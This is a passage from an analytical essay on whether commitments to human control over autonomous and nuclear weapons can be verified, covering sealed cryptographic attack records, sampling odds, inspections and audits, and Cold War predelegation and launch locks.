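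Naming a person for each activation fits delegated command best, because it does not fix who holds the authority. In the jamming example, the record would show the brigade commander for the first tank and the captain for the second, ten minutes later. Someone who has to put their own name to a launch may also ask one more question first. But the army could still name the corporal who pressed the button without making any decision, or print the battalion commander's name on every form. The record would also omit the testers who left the steel plates out of the manual, so the army might use it mainly to blame the captain.

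Combining the last three approaches can reduce these problems. Without having to mention captains, a treaty could require that before each activation, a named person with the power to refuse it sets limits on targets, area, duration and the total number of attacks by everything launched. That person would first have to receive information on the weapon's known errors and whatever the headquarters above knows about civilians and friendly forces in the area. The record would include who delegated the authority and what information they passed on. Each new launch would need a separate decision, and only a brigade commander could approve a launch near an inhabited place.

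At the river, this would require the battalion to tell the captain about the late scouts or record that it had not. It would also allow a company that had lost its radio link to keep fighting under authority it already had. It would give the people on the bus less protection. If nobody had tested the munition against a vehicle with steel plates over its windows, the captain would have received an accurate list of known errors that did not cover such a vehicle, set sensible limits, signed, and still launched.

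## Whether the commitments can be verified

Outsiders know what type of missile struck the school in Minab, where it hit and roughly how many people died. *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI* (Tefera, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) cites a Military Times investigation that found the likely cause was a targeting failure, not a malfunction. But no public evidence shows who approved the strike, what rank that person held or what they saw on their screen. A commitment to human judgment concerns these facts, and the army that fired the missile holds nearly all the evidence about them.

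*Trust but Quantify* (Miars, Riley and colleagues, 2026) states that an arms control agreement is only as strong as the ability to verify compliance with it. An outsider could try to check five things about the drone company at the river.

| What to check | Evidence | Who holds it | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| The munition's design | Hardware, software, test results | The army and the manufacturer | The army loads new software after the inspection |
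| Published doctrine | Manuals, policies, training courses | Anyone can read it | Commanders ignore it, or secret rules override it |
| Who may launch at present | Rules of engagement, orders, messages | Headquarters | A radio message changes the answer within minutes |
| What happened in one attack | Video, settings, commands, names | The unit and its superiors | Somebody deletes, edits or stages the record |
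| How well the captain judged | Time taken, information consulted, decisions in tests | The army and the captain | The captain performs for the camera |

Doctrine is the easiest evidence of compliance to check, but commanders often depart from it. The rules on who may launch would be more useful, but armies keep them secret and could change them before an inspector arrives.

### What an inspector can learn from a weapon

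A 1987 treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, write that inspectors told them apart by measuring the neutrons their warheads gave off. Any trained expert could repeat the measurement and get the same answer. Fujimoto and Benz argue that AI has no equivalent test because researchers cannot yet interpret a neural network well enough to convince other experts of what it will do.

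The river munition has the same wings, camera and warhead whether or not the corporal must approve each dive. Gubrud and Altmann (2013) warned in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* that an army might make such a weapon fully autonomous by "throwing a (software) switch". They considered it "virtually impossible" to prove that its software contains no autonomous option. Altmann (2024) points out in *Verification Is Possible* that even if an army let inspectors read the program, it could load a different one after they left. CSET's *AI Verification*, an older report from a Washington research centre, looked for ways to establish whether a machine contains AI and which functions that AI could control, and noted that few people had proposed practical ones.

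Inspecting the hardware can still settle some questions. A munition with a forty-minute battery cannot search for six hours, and no one can supervise a munition after launch if it has no radio receiver. An inspector who found no receiver could disprove a claim of supervision, but finding one would not confirm the claim, because it would show only that someone could send an order to abort. States that agreed on a maximum search time could partly enforce it by limiting battery size, but this would also reduce the munition's range, which armies would probably resist.

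Another approach would be to build a tamper-resistant device into the weapon. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) distinguishes a device that only reports what the weapon does from one that enforces a rule. An army could stop the reports at any time and then use the weapon as it liked. An enforcing device could block any launch without both a time limit and a named officer, which would give other states a much better guarantee. But a device can enforce only rules that a machine can check, so it could enforce a forty-minute limit but not a requirement for "context-appropriate human judgement". Few armies would want a component designed to stop their weapons firing, especially if an enemy might learn to trigger it.

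### Sealed records

Nobody can prove in advance how a weapon will behave, so Gubrud and Altmann propose a four-step scheme for checking afterwards what it did. They are physicists who worked on the problem for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, which campaigns against autonomous weapons.

1. **Record.** The control station stores the video and data shown to the operator, a view of the operator's hands on the controls, and the commands given. It also stores codes identifying the operator and the responsible commander, who might each carry a physical key that the weapon needs in order to work. The army keeps this record.
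2. **Fingerprint.** A "glass box", whose design is public so that anyone can examine it, runs the record through a cryptographic hash function. This produces a short string of characters, the hash, which comes out different if anybody alters even a single bit of the record. Nobody can work backwards from the hash to the video. The box stores the hash with the time of the attack.
3. **Deposit.** An international organisation collects the hashes during regular inspections, when it also checks that the boxes work. A thief who stole its whole database would get "only strings of gibberish".
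4. **Disclosure on inquiry.** When somebody questions an attack, the organisation asks the army for the original record and computes the hash again. If the two hashes match, nobody has changed the record since the box sealed it.

A second box, on the weapon, records when the weapon fires and receives the hash from the control station. The times in the two boxes should show that the command came before the shot and that the radio link was working.

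In Altmann's later version, the organisation would wait until a record no longer had military value, which might take months but rarely much more than a year. It could choose attacks at random or respond to suspicions, for instance when a swarm splits into more groups than the available operators could have controlled. He thinks the cost would be negligible, since armies already record their remote-controlled attacks. Before any treaty exists, states could leave their hashes with an intermediary they trust.

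The scheme assumes a ban on autonomous weapons, under which a person would choose every target. The CCW expert group's text allows attacks within limits that people set beforehand, so an army following it would have to seal different records. At the river, before the corporal launched at ten past two, the box would need to seal the captain's settings, the reports the captain had read and the order that gave the captain authority to launch.

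The strike at 2:31 is harder to record, because the munition destroys itself and any recorder it carries. Altmann proposes that such weapons send their data to the control station just before they attack. If the enemy jams the link, the record will cover the launch but not the dive. Inspectors could then examine the captain's decision, but they could not tell whether the munition stayed inside its area. Altmann acknowledges that weapons of this kind still need their own rules.

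Sealing works well against later tampering. Suppose the munition destroys an ambulance, and a battalion officer who wants to blame the manufacturer edits the record so that the captain's area seems to end short of the ford. The edited record's hash won't match the deposited one, which the officer cannot replace because it is already in another country.

However, the box will also seal false records. If a corporal uses a sleeping captain's key, the record will name the captain. Gubrud and Altmann admit that it is difficult to prove who gave a command, which is partly why they include video of the operator's hands. But a dishonest army could film hands pressing a button that does nothing while software picks the targets.

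An army could also leave attacks out of its records. The box on the weapon makes this difficult for registered weapons but not for unregistered drones, and many crews in Ukraine build their own drones. Outsiders can compare the deposited hashes with attacks they know about from satellite images, debris or witnesses. If a missile destroys a school and the army has deposited nothing for that time, the gap is evidence that it left the attack out. Outsiders are less likely to notice an attack on a truck on an empty riverbank.

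A record cannot prove that the person who approved an attack thought about it. For the officer with 43 seconds for each target, it would show the time spent and perhaps that the officer never opened the video, which would be good evidence of carelessness. A record of an officer who watched the video for seven minutes is weaker evidence of care, because the officer may have been thinking about something else.

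In *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?*, Gubrud and Altmann argue that sealed records, inspections and national intelligence would together deter cheating, because the military benefits of breaking a ban are "uncertain and hypothetical". One benefit has since become much less hypothetical in Ukraine, where jamming gives an advantage to drones that need no radio link. In 2024, Altmann wrote that researchers still had to study systematically how states might cheat.

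### How many records to check

No organisation could study every attack in a drone war, but a random sample can reveal a lot. Let v be the share of attacks that break the rule and n the number of records checked. One randomly chosen record is clean with probability 1 − v, and all n are clean with probability (1 − v)ⁿ. The chance of finding at least one breach is therefore

1 − (1 − v)ⁿ.

If 2 per cent of attacks break the rule and inspectors check 100 records, this gives

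1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.87.

| Share of attacks that break the rule | 100 records | 300 records | 1,000 records |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 87% | 99.8% | Almost certain |
| 0.5% | 39% | 78% | 99% |
| 0.1% | 10% | 26% | 63% |

The formula assumes that the army has made far more attacks than the inspectors check. If the army made only 1,000 attacks, of which 20 were breaches, the chance of finding at least one breach in 100 records rises slightly, to 88 per cent.

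Sampling catches common breaches well but often misses rare ones, which can still add up to a large number. If an army broke the rule in 3 per cent of 10,000 attacks, or 300 times, a random sample of 100 records would still show no breaches about one time in twenty.

The calculation also requires a complete set of records. Suppose the army with 20 breaches in 1,000 attacks fails to deposit the records of those 20. The inspectors could read all 980 remaining records without finding a breach. They would have to notice that records of 2 per cent of the attacks were missing, which in wartime an army could plausibly blame on broken boxes and lost drones. Checking that the set is complete therefore matters more than reading more of the records.

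Inspectors must also be able to recognise a breach. If they recognise only one in four, a breach rate of 2 per cent looks like 0.5 per cent, and the chance of finding at least one breach in 100 records falls from 87 to 39 per cent. Recognition depends mostly on how states have written the rule. Any inspector can see that a search lasted fifty minutes when the limit was forty, or that no name is recorded for the launch. But two honest inspectors could watch the same recording and disagree about whether the captain's judgment suited the context.

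### Inspections, demonstrations and audits

Much of the recent work on verifying AI agreements concerns the training of large models, not weapons. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) finds that many of the ideal technical tools do not exist yet, but that physical inspections of data centres can often replace them. Inspection suits data centres because they are large buildings that use a great deal of electricity, but a site visit cannot reveal a one-line order letting captains authorise strikes that used to need a colonel's approval.

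Secrecy would be a problem even if inspectors knew where to look. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, argues that the access needed to reassure one side also exposes the other side's secrets. His main example is a monitored limit on AI training, but the argument applies even more strongly to rules of engagement. If the enemy learned that attacks near the ferry village need the battalion commander's approval, it would put its tanks beside the village. Daley wants monitoring that separates evidence of compliance from other information and lets the inspected state check what the inspectors took away. Sealed records partly meet this aim, since inspectors see only the records of attacks they ask about, and only months later.

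He also argues that governments, not engineers, decide how much verification is enough. In early 1963 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year to police a ban on nuclear tests, and Washington wanted seven, though no seismologist had calculated either number. The treaty they signed that year did not cover underground tests, which were the ones that needed inspections. Governments negotiating over autonomous weapons could argue in the same way about whether 100 records are enough or 300.

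States are also reluctant to accuse each other. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention may demand a surprise inspection of another member, but none ever has. AMC Insights (2026), a series from Uppsala University, finds that such inspections go unused when the suspected state has a great power protecting it, and proposes automatic triggers for AI agreements. Selecting attack records at random would also remove the need for an accusation. States could also agree to open the record automatically after any strike that reportedly kills more than a set number of civilians.

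Demonstrations are easier to arrange. An army could invite foreign officers to watch the munitions break off after forty minutes, or a captain ask the battalion for approval near a mock village. Altmann recommends observing manoeuvres and inspecting bases, as European states have done for tanks and artillery. Such visits show what an army can do while observers are present. Failures are more informative, because a munition that flies past its time limit in front of visitors will probably do so in a war.

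Exchanging doctrine takes even less effort. In June 2026 governments and other organisations met in Geneva for an "informal exchange" on military AI. *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (Klare, 2026) calls it the first such gathering under UN auspices. States could tell each other at such meetings which echelon normally launches an autonomous weapon, and what a company may do when it loses contact. Nobody could check the answers at the time, but if a captured order later showed lieutenants doing what a government had reserved for colonels, other governments could ask about that specific contradiction instead of complaining about a vague phrase.

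Fujimoto and Benz think it may be too early for formal limits on military AI, and see more immediate promise in confidence-building measures, which reduce risk through openness and cooperation. SIPRI's *Pragmatic approaches to governance at the AI–nuclear nexus* (2025) suggests two American–Soviet agreements as models, one from 1972 on incidents at sea and one from 1989 on dangerous military activities. Both dealt with how forces behaved, not how many weapons they had. A similar agreement could require a prompt report when an autonomous weapon crosses a border or attacks the wrong ship. The other side would usually know about such an incident already, so a false report would be risky. Mistakes known only to the side that made them would probably go unreported.

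Domestic auditors with the right clearances can see far more than foreign inspectors. They can read the current rules of engagement, compare them with the logs and interview the captain. They could also test an officer's judgment directly by hiding 20 false targets among 180 real ones in an exercise. A major who rejects 18 of the false targets and 9 of the real ones is clearly telling them apart, while one who approves all 200 isn't screening them at all. Foreign inspectors are unlikely to get permission for such a test, and sealed records can't replace it.

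Domestic auditors work for the government they are checking, which weakens their audits as a form of verification. The Senate's draft would give American auditors better records, but the administration could try to cut their budget, as it has with the Pentagon's testing office. A rival government would have little reason to believe the auditors' reports in any case. Allies might believe them, and so might the country's own legislature if its members could read the classified version.

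### Promises that nobody checks

States regularly respect some weapons bans that have no system for checking compliance. Gubrud and Altmann cite the bans on dumdum bullets, which expand inside the body, on fragments that X-rays cannot detect, and on blinding lasers. An unverified commitment can also change what happens inside an army, because instructors teach it, lawyers cite it when they review a new weapon, and a captain can quote it when refusing an order. Private groups can do some of the checking, as the Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor does for two treaties that lack an inspectorate.

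Governments can also insist on verification to avoid an agreement. Altmann recalls that they have sometimes called a treaty unverifiable when they had other reasons for opposing it.

The strongest evidence against relying on unverified commitments is the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no formal verification. The Soviet Union joined it and then ran a huge secret weapons programme. Altmann adds that even an honest government will be tempted to cheat if it fears that its rivals are cheating. An empty promise can also do harm by giving people a false sense of safety. SIPRI quotes experts who consider pledges of human control over nuclear weapons "little more than an illusion of safety" unless governments add benchmarks.

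The bans that Gubrud and Altmann mention are not very close precedents. Armies gave up little when they renounced dumdum bullets, and a surgeon can recognise the wounds these bullets cause. An autonomous munition can give an army a large advantage, and its crater does not show whether a person steered it to the target.

Even without inspectors, armies would be more likely to keep some commitments than others. Recording who is responsible before each launch barely hinders an army in battle, so it has little reason to cheat. A promise that munitions will break off when the enemy jams them is harder to keep, because a brigade in danger of being overrun would badly need those munitions and be under strong pressure to break the promise. If governments can verify only a few commitments, they should concentrate on the ones that are hardest to keep in battle.

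### Who can order a nuclear strike

Nuclear weapons ought to be an easier case, because few people may order their use and governments have negotiated over them for more than sixty years. According to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024), the two leaders met in Lima on 16 November 2024 and endorsed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". In the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024), Biden's national security adviser said the two countries had never made this statement before. Dawn reported that an official Chinese summary repeated the point. A speaker in ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI* considered it a win to get one sentence into both governments' accounts, but said "I wouldn't call it an agreement."

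In that sentence, the two leaders did not specify whose control they meant. Some national pledges do specify this, according to the Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*. Britain promised in 2022 to keep "human political control" of its nuclear weapons, which seems to rule out leaving the decision to an admiral. The American pledge, which the Trump administration repeated in May 2026, concerns the president's decisions. In a report to a 2026 conference, Russia mentioned strict oversight by its highest military and political leadership.

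None of these governments has offered a way to check its pledge. The Arms Control Association found no agreed definitions, and no active talks among the main nuclear powers on enforcing the principle. An article in War on the Rocks concludes that even if every nuclear state made the pledge, there would be "no simple way to verify these commitments".

In the late 1950s, an outsider could have been badly wrong about who could order an American nuclear strike. President Dwight Eisenhower had secretly authorized several senior commanders to use nuclear weapons without asking him if an attack made it impossible to consult him or left no time to do so. Burr (2001), an analyst at the National Security Archive, a research group that obtains declassified documents, published the instructions. They covered both a nuclear attack on the United States and a major assault on large American forces abroad.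 If the Soviet Union and its allies had overrun American troops in West Germany with ordinary tanks, the commander in Europe could have responded with nuclear weapons. The authority lasted only until somebody could reach the president or a successor.

Eisenhower tightened the wording several times so that nobody would assume the authority "through accident or misinformation". He also worried about secrecy, so only six or seven commanders were to read the instructions, and each had to certify that he had shown them to nobody else. His secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, feared that allied governments would find out and try to restrict the weapons or expel American forces.

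Dwight Eisenhower's instructions allowing commanders to use nuclear weapons in some emergencies without presidential approval stayed in force after he left office. The National Security Archive's *First Documented Evidence That U.S. Presidents Predelegated Nuclear Weapons Release Authority* (1998) recounts that an aide, McGeorge Bundy, warned John F. Kennedy in January 1961 that a subordinate who could not reach the president might "start the thermonuclear holocaust on his own initiative". Kennedy left the instructions in place, and they remained in force during the Cuban missile crisis. In January 1963 Defense Secretary Robert McNamara worried that a commander might mistake an accidental explosion for an all-out attack, but the following year he recommended an updated version of the instructions, which Lyndon Johnson approved.

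A historian mentioned the instructions in print in the early 1980s, more than twenty years after Eisenhower approved them. The government released their text in 2001 but withheld parts because a defence official objected that they related to current war plans. In the State Department's edition of the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, SAC*, the section on operational limits consists of the words "text not declassified". It is not publicly known whether any such delegation survives. In 1998 the White House refused to comment, but other sources told the Los Angeles Times that some elements of the delegation still existed (*Ike Delegated Approval for Nuclear Strike, Files Show*).

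Throughout those decades a human would have made the decision, so an American president could truthfully have signed the Lima sentence in 1960. A claim that only the president could order a nuclear strike would have been false, but Moscow could not have disproved it even by inspecting every bomber and missile.

Sealing the instructions would have helped only a little. If Eisenhower had sealed them by depositing a hash of each paragraph in 1959, historians could have confirmed in 2001 that the released paragraphs were genuine. A single hash of the whole document would not have worked, because it can't be checked against a censored copy. Until the release, the Soviet Union would have learned from the deposit that a secret document existed, but not what it authorised.

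### What a lock shows

A lock seems like better evidence because it is a physical object. In June 1962 Kennedy decided to put coded locks on all American nuclear weapons assigned to NATO, including those for allied forces. His government worried that an ally might seize a weapon, or that someone might make "a Psychotic Attempt to Fire One", a phrase quoted by the National Security Archive. A memo from his science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, attached to the White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (1962), explains that bombs and longer-range missiles would not function until somebody entered a preset number.

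Wiesner also wrote that commanders could keep the lock's code "at any echelon of command". If necessary, the American officer guarding the weapon could hold it, which would leave the weapon as ready to use as it was without the lock. An inspector who examined the lock would learn that somebody needed a code, but not whether it was held in Washington or by a lieutenant standing next to the bomb.

Something similar happened with the Minuteman, the American intercontinental missile. Blair (2015), a former launch officer who became a researcher at Princeton, describes a panel in the underground launch centres with eight dials for an unlocking code. Until 1977 the crews had to make sure that all eight were set to zero. They knew the code, so the panel could not stop them from launching without authority. In 1977 Strategic Air Command, which ran the missiles, removed the code from the launch centres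 and arranged to send it with the launch order. It wanted to save money on crews by letting one of the two officers sleep on duty, so it needed a technical safeguard against the officer who stayed awake.

The Air Force later told Congress that nobody had ever used a code of eight zeros to enable or launch a Minuteman, but Blair's evidence is much stronger than this denial. A 1973 manual states that the dials would normally stand at 00000000, and Strategic Air Command's history for 1977 describes removing the code from the launch centres. Congress controls the Air Force's budget and can summon its generals, yet the Air Force gave it a misleading account of a lock from decades earlier. A foreign inspector would have had much less chance of learning the truth while the missiles were on alert.

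Outsiders can therefore count missiles and examine locks, but they cannot verify who holds the authority to use them, even when very few people do. Declassified documents, defectors and intercepted messages may reveal it, sometimes decades later. A government that wanted to prove who holds this authority would also have a strong reason not to. If Washington convinced Moscow that only the president could order a launch, Moscow would learn that killing the president might prevent retaliation. Eisenhower's instructions were meant to remove that possibility. The brigade at the river has the same problem on a smaller scale. If it could prove that the drone company never attacks without the brigade commander's approval, the enemy would know that jamming the commander's radio could stop the attacks.
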